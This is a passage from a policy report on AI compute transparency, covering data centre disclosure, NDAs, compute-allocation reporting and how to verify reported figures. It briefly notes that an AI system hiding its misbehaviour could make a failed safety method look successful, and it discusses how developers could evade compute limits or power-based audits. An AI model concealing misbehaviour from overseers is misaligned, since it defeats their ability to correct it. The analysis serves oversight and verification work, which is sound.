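At 40% utilization, the chips at Abilene could together complete the hypothetical training run of 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days, if a fast enough network connected all eight buildings. Satellite images don't show whether such a network exists, or whether the site is training a model or answering customers' questions. OpenAI's use of the site is public because the companies announced it, but Epoch AI notes that rental arrangements are often secret.

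Tenants can also change. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI planned to expand at Abilene but decided to put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took a 900 MW site next door. A researcher who assumed from the location that the new buildings were OpenAI's would have credited it with 900 MW that belongs to Microsoft.

Estimates for whole companies have the same limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five developers used at the end of 2025. The range for SpaceXAI is narrow, from 551,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, because the company ran its own data centres. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI could tell that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between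 research and inference only because the relevant figures had become public.

### Nondisclosure agreements

Satellite images show nothing until construction begins, so they are little help to people who live near a proposed site. By then, officials have usually settled what residents care about, such as the water supply, the grid connection and tax breaks. In many American projects, officials have also signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). Researchers in Virginia found NDAs in at least 25 of the 31 data centre projects they surveyed, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

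The same article documents Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. Applied Digital, a data centre company from Dallas, signed NDAs with members of the state's economic development agency in December 2024. The agreements called the project "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". At least five state senators signed, as did every member of the local board that negotiated the deal. The board approved the project on 23 April 2026 at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. The project's first phase will draw 300 MW, roughly what 200,000 homes use on a summer day. At a town hall in June, officials and the company told residents that an environmental study had found negligible effects, but said they would not release the study.

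Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, said the main reason for the NDAs was securities law. News of a large project can move a listed company's share price, and an NDA helps stop officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. This is a good reason for secrecy before the announcement, but it can't explain why the environmental study was still secret a month later.

Developers also want to compare sites privately. *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) reports that nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) keep competing towns from learning which properties a developer is considering. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, told Type Investigations (*A muzzle on elected officials*, 2026) that the state could not negotiate with businesses without NDAs. Pat Garofalo, of the American Economic Liberties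 Project, argues that NDAs weaken governments, because officials who don't know what other places have offered can't tell whether they are offering too much.

Louisiana's record counts against Bourgeois's claim. No elected official signed an NDA with her agency in the last four years of the previous governor's term. Officials in West Feliciana Parish, where a $10 billion data centre is under construction, refused to sign NDAs and posted the water and power agreements, land appraisals and the full contract online. Residents know what their government gave the company, though they still worry about water and noise.

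Developers have reason to fear early publicity. Saxena reports that at least 14 Ohio municipalities passed bans or restrictions on data centres in November 2026. But if residents would stop a project if they learned about it in time to object, that is a reason to tell them.

Microsoft said in March that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November. These promises don't always cover partners and contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. Ending NDAs doesn't guarantee disclosure either. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) describes an agreement between Google and a Georgia water authority in which page after page is blacked out.

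### Attacks on data centres

In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In July Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Six months after the drone strikes, Amazon said it could not restore some customers' data (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, and it could not recover data in one of its three UAE zones, which are groups of data centres kept separate so that one failure doesn't stop the others. On 30 November a senior Iranian official threatened American-linked data centres in the Middle East if the United States attacked again (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026).

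Military attack is therefore a real risk, but keeping addresses secret is a weak defence against it. Amazon doesn't normally publish the addresses of its data centres, and Iran hit them anyway. Governments can buy the same satellite images as Epoch AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also expect that intelligence agencies could locate AI chips by combining supply-chain records, power consumption and open sources.

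The UAE had planned a single 5 GW campus near Abu Dhabi, and Iran named the campus as a target. In response to the war, the UAE now plans a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

Sabotage by individuals or small groups is a different problem, because they have fewer ways to find a target. In 2021 the FBI arrested a Texas man who planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. Hiding an address might delay such an attacker, but not for long if the site is large, because Epoch AI's directory is free to use and local people know where the building is. Stacie McDonald, who helps developers communicate with residents, told Saxena that construction workers "tell the whole town".

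Location matters even less for the theft of model weights. A thief who breaks in over the internet doesn't need a street address, and an employee who steals the weights already knows it. The address would help someone who wanted to bribe the building's staff or get inside, but only if they also knew the building held the model.

Government advice and rules on security focus on protecting the site itself. The UK has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024, and its security agencies advise owners on perimeters, computer rooms, staff and suppliers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect their physical infrastructure, whether or not the public knows where it is.

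### Which facts to publish

The case for publishing a site's address and total power is strong. Both are hard to hide at a large site, so publishing them would tell a capable attacker little. A register could give attackers a convenient list of targets ranked by size, but Epoch AI already publishes such a ranking. A register would reveal more about smaller sites, which outsiders often miss. A size threshold would exclude most of these, and an exemption for defence sites, like the one in the EU's label scheme, would protect others.

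Residents would gain much more, because they could have an official figure before the vote instead of an estimate that could be wrong by 40%. The security argument is also weakest at that stage, because there is no building to attack and no model weights to steal.

A site's internal layout, by contrast, should stay private. Neighbours need to know how much water a site will use and how many generators it will run, but not where the servers are or how guards control the doors, which an attacker would want to know. Permit applications often include blueprints, so local governments could publish the water and generator figures and withhold the floor plans. This would hide far less than blacking out most of a water agreement.

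The location where a developer trains or stores a particular model should also stay confidential. Satellite images don't reveal it, so publishing it would give attackers new information. Secrecy matters most before release, when the weights may be stored in only one or two places and an attack could destroy months of work. Once a model has customers, its developer usually keeps copies in many data centres, so the location of any one copy matters less. The public has little use for this information, because a site's effect on the grid and water supply is the same whichever model it runs. People who want to know the emissions from using a model need to know only which region handles their requests.

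## Which figures would help safety oversight?

People who oversee AI safety need to know what a developer's machines can do and what the developer uses them for. Governments chose PUE and WUE for energy and water policy, and neither ratio helps with those questions. A site with 2,000 accelerators and a site with 500,000 can both have a PUE of 1.2.

Installed IT power is more useful, because it limits how many chips a site can run. The type of chip also matters. Huawei's chips, for example, are much less efficient than those at Abilene. The number and type of accelerators give a site's peak speed, and a FLOP count measures how much computation the developer actually did.

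| Figure | Safety question | When officials need it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a model | Does this model need testing and closer supervision? | Before training, or at the latest before anyone uses the model |
| Total capacity | Who could train a very large model, and how fast? | Every quarter |
| Planned large runs | What is coming, and is the developer ready to test and protect it? | Months before the run |
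| Compute allocation | Is AI taking over the developer's research? | Every quarter, and within days of a large change |
| Share given to safety work | Is safety research keeping up? | Once or twice a year |

### Training compute for each model

Training compute works best as a filter. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Limitations in AI Regulation* that officials should use it to pick out models for closer examination, such as capability tests and risk assessments. The results, and not training compute alone, should then inform which precautions a developer must take.

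The figure is much less useful if developers disclose it only at public launch, because they can use a model internally as soon as training ends. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal AI rules from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites evidence that models can reach dangerous capability levels inside a company before the public can use them. The EU requires developers to notify officials within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which is early enough.

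Two models trained with the same total compute can differ widely in ability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, training methods differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute, most clearly in the case of training that teaches models to reason at length. A developer that moved 10²⁵ FLOP from pretraining to reasoning training could therefore get a different model with the same total. A breakdown of compute by training stage would show the change.

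Compute used after training can also substitute for training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts at each answer or reasons for longer. The second model would fall below every general threshold in force, including the EU's.

### Total capacity

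A developer's total capacity sets an upper limit on everything else it could report. Quarterly figures are frequent enough, since new buildings take months to fill with chips. Outsiders already estimate total capacity for five developers, some of which rent most of their chips from other companies.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the compute each developer uses for research and inference, including what it rents. A reporting rule would also need to distinguish a chip's owner from its user. If Amazon reported the New Carlisle chips as owner and Anthropic reported them as user, adding the two reports would count each chip twice.

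A developer's total computing capacity can overstate the size of the model it could train. Suppose a company has ten of the example clusters, each with 20,000 accelerators. If a fast network connects them all, the company could train a model with 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP in nine days. If the clusters are separate, it might instead train ten such models over 90 days, one on each cluster. The total is the same in both cases, so officials would also need to know the largest number of chips that can work on one job.

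Reports from the leading developers would also leave out most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest serves other companies' products, but some is for rent, and a developer outside the reporting rules could rent it for a large training run.

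### Planned large runs

Advance notice gives officials time to arrange tests and check security before the weights exist. A report filed after training may come too late for either. Suppose the example run starts on 2 January and a rule requires developers to report each quarter's training within 30 days of the quarter's end. The run finishes on 2 April, but officials may not hear of it until 30 April. The Commerce Department's abandoned proposal would have avoided this by asking for plans six months ahead.

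Officials should expect some planned runs never to happen. A developer might cancel a run because it found a cheaper method, ran short of chips or decided that the risk was too high. Without an explanation, officials could mistake a technical problem for caution. A notice could also miss important training, because a developer may improve an existing model through many smaller rounds of reinforcement learning instead of one long run. Only officials should receive this figure, because it is the most commercially sensitive of all and rivals could learn from it about a product that doesn't exist yet.

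### How a developer divides its compute

Developers increasingly use AI to build AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signers feared that AI systems would soon do nearly all AI research, and that progress would become too fast for people to supervise.

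*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this automation. One is how a developer divides its compute, measured in FLOP, among pretraining, later stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. Internal inference means running models for the company's own staff, including the AI agents that write code and help with research.

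Internal inference should grow as AI agents take over more of the research. A human researcher needs chips only to run an experiment, while an AI agent also uses inference compute to think of the experiment, write the code and read the results.

Growth in internal inference alone proves little, because a company that buys more chips will probably use more of them for everything. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal inference with the compute that serves customers. The table makes this comparison for two possible outcomes at a hypothetical company that triples its compute in a year.

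| Use of compute | This year | Next year, ordinary growth | Next year, AI does more research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Experiments | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Internal inference | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Serving customers | 40 | 120 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Internal inference ÷ serving customers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The ratio stays at 0.25 in the second column even though internal inference triples, an increase that might look alarming by itself. In the last column, the company uses as much inference internally as it does to serve all its customers, which would give an official good reason to ask what the internal models were doing.

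The ratio can also mislead. If the company in the last column made its research agents three times as efficient, the same work would take 30 units instead of 90, and the ratio would be 0.33. Chan and colleagues warn about such efficiency gains and about market conditions. A company that lost customers, for example, might give the spare chips to its staff, which would raise the ratio even if research hadn't changed. Companies may also sort the same work into different categories. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, so one developer might record it as training and another as inference.

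A more serious problem is that inference may be a small part of the compute that AI controls. Suppose an agent uses 200 accelerator-hours to design and write an experiment, which then runs for 20,000 accelerator-hours. A breakdown by activity would put about 1% of that compute under internal inference and 99% under experiments, the same category as an experiment designed by a person. It would help to disclose how much compute is used for AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones, as IFP suggests.

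Other metrics can help to interpret the allocation. Chan and colleagues define the capital share as

compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

The capital share is the fraction of total research and development (R&D) spending, including salaries, that goes to compute. A company that spends $4 billion on compute for R&D and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If its compute spending rises to $9 billion and the rest stays the same, the share rises to 90%. That increase could mean that AI is replacing people or that the company is training larger models. Figures on how the company allocates its compute would help show which, because larger models would increase the compute used for training and replacing people would increase the compute used for internal inference.

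Even together, these metrics reflect automation that has already happened, and they may not show a sudden acceleration in progress. Chan and colleagues describe a company where AI does almost all the work, but progress is still limited by one task that only humans can do, such as choosing the research direction. Once AI can do that task too, progress could speed up dramatically while the compute figures barely move. A change in compute allocation can therefore give officials a reason to investigate, but steady figures should not reassure them much.

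Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high. Leading developers probably already track their compute closely to manage costs and reserve chips months ahead for training. The main work would be sorting jobs into categories, which software could do by tagging each job sent to a cluster. Outsiders can make rough estimates from a company's spending, but can't break them down into the finer categories. Chan and colleagues also rate the metric as highly sensitive, because rivals could learn both how much compute a company has and how productive its research is. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published industry-wide totals.

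*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a possible underlying record in which each entry would give the accelerator-hours a job used, along with details such as the type of work, the user, the chip and the model. The company would convert hours on different chips to a common unit, sort the entries into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the shares. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research normally takes 66% of a company's compute, and 20% when the company is deliberately slowing down.

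At least one developer has shown that such sorting is possible. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work took about 12% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publicly tracking compute allocation, how much of AI R&D is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents.

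A single week is a small sample, since one large training run could change every share. Outsiders also can't read 12% as the proportion of research that AI does. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI. They studied internal data from mid-August to late October, so the two sets of figures cover different periods. Together, though, the figures suggest that progress can speed up considerably while AI uses a modest share of a company's research compute, so officials shouldn't wait for that share to become a majority to take an interest.

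The pace of AI progress also affects how often officials need the figures. If progress is twice as fast as last year, three months bring as much change as six months did then.

### The proposal for regular filings

ARI proposes mandatory reporting on automated research. Its blueprint covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The timetable follows that of the US securities regulator, which requires listed companies to file quarterly reports and disclose major events within days.

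Every quarter, each developer would report the share of its compute devoted to autonomous AI work in each of four categories of research. It would also report what share of the AI's output humans reviewed and whether that review met a legal test of meaningful oversight. The test would cover, for example, whether reviewers can step in before the AI's work enters the wider research process and whether they have time to check it properly. If automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have to file an update within four business days of discovering the change.

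The filings would be confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests. The government would publish an annual report on the industry as a whole. Developers would publish summaries only for the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive. A filing that raised concerns could lead to an examination of the developer's internal records.

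This design handles the case of an agent that launches a large experiment, provided the rules count compute that AI directs as autonomous work. ARI leaves such measurement rules to a regulator. The regulator would also have to set a numerical threshold for a material change, since the four-day deadline would have little effect without one. For instance, the regulator could require an update whenever the autonomous share in any category rose by ten percentage points.

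A share alone would also hide growth. Suppose a developer devotes 12% of its research compute to autonomous work in two successive years, while its total research compute triples. Its AI systems now have three times as much compute, but the reported share is still 12%. The regulator should therefore also ask for the total in FLOP or accelerator-hours. The annual industry-wide report might also reveal individual companies' figures, because ARI expects to cover only a handful of developers.

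ARI's framework got new attention in October, when *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described an ARI plan to give the federal government a closer look at how AI is used to develop new models. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

IFP wants much the same information but opposes a legal mandate to disclose it. It asks companies to voluntarily publish breakdowns of their compute by task. It argues that the public interest in automated research outweighs commercial concerns, and that publication would let outside experts model the trends. It thinks mandates should cover risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection.

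The record of voluntary disclosure supports ARI's position. Chan and colleagues note that many leading developers stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024, and most of those in the 2025 transparency index reported little about compute. A company whose figures looked bad would have the strongest reason to stop publishing. IFP is right that outside researchers can't use confidential filings, but officials could release the figures once they are no longer sensitive.

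### The share given to safety work

Chan and colleagues fear that AI will speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, because progress on safety is harder to measure. For example, an AI system that hides its misbehaviour may make a failed safety method look successful. A developer's safety share would show whether it was shifting resources to safety to keep up. Since one week can be unrepresentative, averages over six months or a year would be more useful than frequent updates.

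The share of compute used for safety depends on which total it is measured against. Anthropic's 6% is a share of its R&D compute. If, for illustration, R&D took 60% of all the company's compute, safety work would take 3.6% of the whole. The share can also fall while safety compute grows. A company that goes from 6% of 100 units to 4% of 300 has doubled its safety compute, from 6 units to 12.

Compute is also a poor measure of some safety work. Researchers studying how a small model works internally may need few chips but many months, while a routine set of automated tests may use a great deal of compute. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) says that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Such a move might barely change safety's share of compute, but it would change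 the number of researchers on each team, which Chan and colleagues propose counting.

Companies also have an incentive to count borderline work as safety work. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could classify it as safety or product work. A published target would strengthen that incentive. Officials should ask for a list of the projects included in the percentage, with the two or three largest borderline ones reported separately.

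Without such figures, outsiders count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, another forum post, compares companies by their published output. It acknowledges that its biggest fault is weighting every item equally, so a short blog post counts as much as a year's research. It also leaves out unpublished work, which probably includes most of these companies' capabilities research.

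### Could an outsider confirm Anthropic's delay?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two self-imposed limits in an essay that followed an earlier essay, from September, calling for slower development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

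To confirm the delay, an outsider would first need to know the original plan. A run that starts in January looks the same whether the company postponed it or always meant to start then. A notice filed in the summer, giving the run's expected start date and size, would show which was true. The EU has a similar requirement: a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. But the developer must estimate compute, not when training will start, and the documentation form covers how many days training took but not the dates.

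The outsider would then need a record of what Anthropic's chips did during those weeks. Electricity figures wouldn't help, because the company could give the chips to customers or to other research, and the sites would draw as much power as before. Quarterly allocation figures would help a little. If the postponed run would have taken 30% of the company's compute for the last six weeks of the year, its absence would lower pretraining's share of fourth-quarter compute by about 14 percentage points. Weekly figures would show a 30-point drop and the date it ended.

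These figures would have to cover all the compute the company can use. A single cluster like the example could perform 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six weeks and would need only 28 MW, about 2% of the IT power at Colossus 2. Anthropic uses sites that belong to several owners, so proving that one site was running no pretraining would not rule it out at the others. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any limit by doing the prohibited work on chips that auditors can't see. How auditors could check that the figures are complete is a separate problem.

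The 14-day wait is harder to confirm. Shares of compute don't help, because Anthropic's staff can keep using the previous model, so internal inference would look normal. An outsider would need the date the new model became usable and a log of every job that ran it. Dean and Larsen's record, which names the model and the type of work, contains most of this. An entry in the first 14 days that paired the new model with capabilities research would show a breach.

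Even with the log, someone would have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Anthropic presumably has to test a new model during the wait, and a test of how well it writes code for AI experiments could also show researchers how to improve it. Lifland describes how staff could also get around such a wait by doing the research with a model released to customers or with another company's model, neither of which would appear as internal use of the restricted one. The starting date also needs a definition. A model improves gradually during training, so a company could use an early version for research weeks before declaring the final one finished.

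No current law would give the public any of these figures. The alternative to public disclosure is to let a few outsiders look directly. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators with employee-like access, according to the section headings in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such evaluators could read the job logs and report whether the company kept to its limits, without publishing the logs.

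METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of what the public would learn. It says that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. Redaction would do less harm for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a run started before January, because the conclusion is most of what the public needs.

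The amount of compute that Anthropic used for experiments and internal inference between November and January would be more informative than the start date of the training run, because research continues while a run is delayed. Confirming the six-week delay would not show that it slowed AI development. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The difference comes partly from the continuing research. Lifland argues that improved methods accumulate unused during the delay, so progress can jump when training resumes.

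### Do falling costs make the figures obsolete?

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses more dangerous models each year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach at first, and that amount falls threefold every year. After two years it would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, and after three years 3.7 × 10²⁴, below even the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, more harmless models would exceed the threshold as developers bought more chips.

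This is a strong objection to fixing one number in law but a weaker one to reporting, because officials need to know how much compute recent models took and how well they performed to adjust a threshold sensibly. Chan and colleagues propose a metric for this, the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given test result. ARI would have the regulator review its threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. The FRONTIER Act would prevent that kind of correction because it lets officials raise thresholds but never lower them.

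Research that makes training more efficient may not need large runs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. The compute required for the more compute-intensive improvements doubled each year, but Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would do much to stop such work. Notices of large runs would not cover these small experiments. An allocation report would include them, but only as part of the total for experiments.

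### Is compute too rough a guide to danger?

Ansari argues that developers now add capability after training, for example by giving a model tools and memory to act as an agent, or by compressing it to run on ordinary computers. Training compute does not reflect these changes, so the threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

The developer of a harmless model above the compute threshold has to do some paperwork and perhaps a round of tests, but a dangerous model below it may get no official attention at all. Ansari accepts compute as an initial filter but not as a complete system, and Heim and Koessler hold a similar view. Their position is sound as long as officials have another way to find the models that the filter misses, such as incident reports, whistleblowers or tests of smaller models that perform unusually well.

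The criticism applies less to compute allocation, a figure meant to show who or what is doing the research. Officials could learn this without assuming that more FLOP makes a model more dangerous. But the figure is ambiguous, because internal inference could rise for several innocent reasons.

### Would anyone use the reports?

Officials might collect the figures and do nothing with them. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers took effect, and the American survey of early 2024 never led to regular reports. Governments could reduce this risk by deciding in advance how they would respond to a given figure. IFP proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. The government would encourage a company that crossed one to move resources to safety research or to serving customers. ARI would let the regulator examine a developer whose filing raised questions.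 A simple rule could require a meeting within two weeks if internal inference exceeded the compute used to serve customers.

Misreading is harder to prevent. METR's reviewers had weeks of internal data and interviews with staff but still found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. An official who saw only one percentage per quarter would know far less, and a newspaper might report an accounting change as a leap towards self-improving AI.

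Officials should treat a surprising figure as a reason to ask questions, not as a finding. They would also need the previous year's figures recalculated whenever a company changed its categories, or the trend would be meaningless. Companies might still understate automation for fear of intervention, as Chan and colleagues warn. ARI tries to weaken that motive by penalising knowingly false statements, protecting developers that correct honest mistakes, and promising that no developer would be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone.

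## How could reported figures be checked?

An official or auditor can check a reported figure against other records of the same activity. For a training run, these include the developer's job logs, invoices from the cloud company or chip seller, the electricity company's meter readings, and satellite photos of the cooling equipment. The records from outside the developer don't measure training compute directly, but a false figure is harder to sustain if it has to agree with all of them.

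Erben and colleagues say a developer could break the EU's rules by understating the compute of a declared model or by not declaring a model at all. Comparing records of the same run can expose an understatement. Finding an undeclared run is harder because officials would have to account for everything the developer's chips did.

### Comparing the records of one run

If the developer of the example run reported it accurately, the records should show roughly the following:

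| Record | Who keeps it | Expected contents |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Developer | 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days |
| Invoices | Cloud company | 43.2 million accelerator-hours |
| Purchase records, if the developer owns the chips | Chip seller | 20,000 accelerators |
| Electricity meter | Electricity company and data centre operator | 72,600 MWh |
| Satellite images | Anyone | Cooling for 20 to 39 MW of IT power |

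To convert FLOP to electricity, an inspector first calculates how long the chips ran. At 40% of its peak speed, each accelerator performs 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the reported total takes about 43.2 million accelerator-hours. That corresponds to the 72,600 MWh already calculated for the run.

Suppose the meter shows 109,000 MWh instead, half as much again. There are several possible reasons:

- **Unreported work.** At the same efficiency, the extra electricity would cover another 0.62 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
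- **A wrong efficiency figure.** A PUE of 1.8 instead of 1.2 would explain the whole difference. So would a utilization of 27% instead of 40%, because the chips would have needed half as many hours again.
- **Work that the developer doesn't have to count.** Chips often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips actually did 1.5 × 10²⁵. The European Commission exempts this repetition, failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

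The other records narrow the possibilities. If the invoices show 43.2 million accelerator-hours, low utilization can't be the cause. If the separate meter that EU operators keep for computing equipment shows 60,500 MWh, the excess went into cooling and electrical losses. If it shows about 90,800 MWh, the servers themselves used more than expected, and the inspector should ask what they were running.

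An inspector looking for undeclared runs would instead add up all declared uses of a developer's chips and compare the total with the chips' capacity. A developer with 200,000 accelerators has 432 million accelerator-hours in 90 days. If it can document 95% of them, the remaining 21.6 million would be enough for 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Few projects could document 95% of their chip time. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open Swiss language model, gives about 2 million GPU-hours for the logged training runs, out of an allocation of 9 million. The other 7 million include later training stages, evaluations, experiments, reserved chips that sat idle, and some training missing from the logs. The developers openly published both numbers, but an inspector with only the logs and the allocation could not have explained 78% of the chip time.

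### How wide the tolerance must be

Nearly all the error in estimating FLOP from electricity use comes from the conversion, not the electricity meter. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that common classes of billing meter are accurate to between 0.1% and 0.5%.

Large AI sites run at an average of only 60% to 80% of their capacity, so an honest developer's meter might show 43,600 to 58,100 MWh. An inspector who expected 72,600 MWh, the total at full capacity, could overlook other work that used up to 29,000 MWh.

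Default values for utilization can mislead in the same way. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%, but *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a measured average of about 21% for one open model, which used 250,000 GPU-hours and 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. An official who applied 50% to the same hours would get about 1.35 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model, while the reported total is below it. Officials should therefore ask for measured utilization and power wherever a developer has them.

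Even figures from a single paragraph can be inconsistent. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version of the Swiss model, gives around 6 million GPU-hours and 5 GWh for the main run, and assumes 560 watts per chip. But 6 million GPU-hours at 560 watts is only 3.4 GWh. The 5 GWh matches 4,096 chips running for 90 days, which allows for failures and other overheads that the 6 million GPU-hours leave out.

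Erben and colleagues suggest that officials treat a gap of more than tenfold between two estimates of a model's compute as evidence of non-compliance. Such a wide margin protects honest developers, but a report that understated a run's compute fivefold would pass. Smaller gaps should at least lead to questions, and the threshold for asking them should depend on which records are being compared. An invoice and a job log for the same chips should agree much more closely than an electricity bill and a FLOP total.

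Operators might also try to evade such checks, so the tolerance can't be based only on honest developers' errors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most undeclared work that could go unnoticed even if a meter measured total energy perfectly, as a share of everything a chip could do in the period. They based this on their measurements of how much the energy per operation varies on an NVIDIA A100, an older GPU. The same kind of 16-bit calculation took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the numbers involved.

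| What the inspector knows | Undeclared work that could remain | Same share of the example cluster's 90-day capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | Up to 116% | 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Also how much energy the declared work takes when the inspector repeats it | Up to 34% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Also that any undeclared work resembles one of two tested AI workloads | Up to 7.1% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
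| Also that the chip was never cold and idle | Up to 5.9% | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The top figure exceeds 100% because it is a percentage of the chip's capacity with 16-bit numbers, and the chip works faster with 8-bit numbers. All four figures are worst cases that a real operator might not be able to reach. In a laboratory test under the conditions of the first row, Kimpson and colleagues reached 41%.

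The last column is only an illustration, because the measurements come from one type of chip and nobody has extended the method to a whole data centre. Even so, the tightest limit would allow more than 10²⁵ FLOP of other computation on the example cluster. Improving on the first row also requires knowing the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it from outside is ready for use. Without the clock speed, repeating the work barely helps. An energy total can therefore reveal a large discrepancy, but it can't show that a site ran no other computation.

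### Recognising training from its power use

Rapid power readings, unlike a total, can help show whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second. Power drops by roughly 30% in each pause. Answering customers' questions doesn't produce this steady rhythm, because requests of different lengths constantly start and finish.

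In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) wrote a program that searches a meter's readings for this rhythm. The program can follow the rhythm when it speeds up or slows down, which happens in real runs when, for example, a chip overheats. They tested it on simulated data for a site where one large job had 90% of the peak power and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The large job was either training or the inference that the operator had declared.

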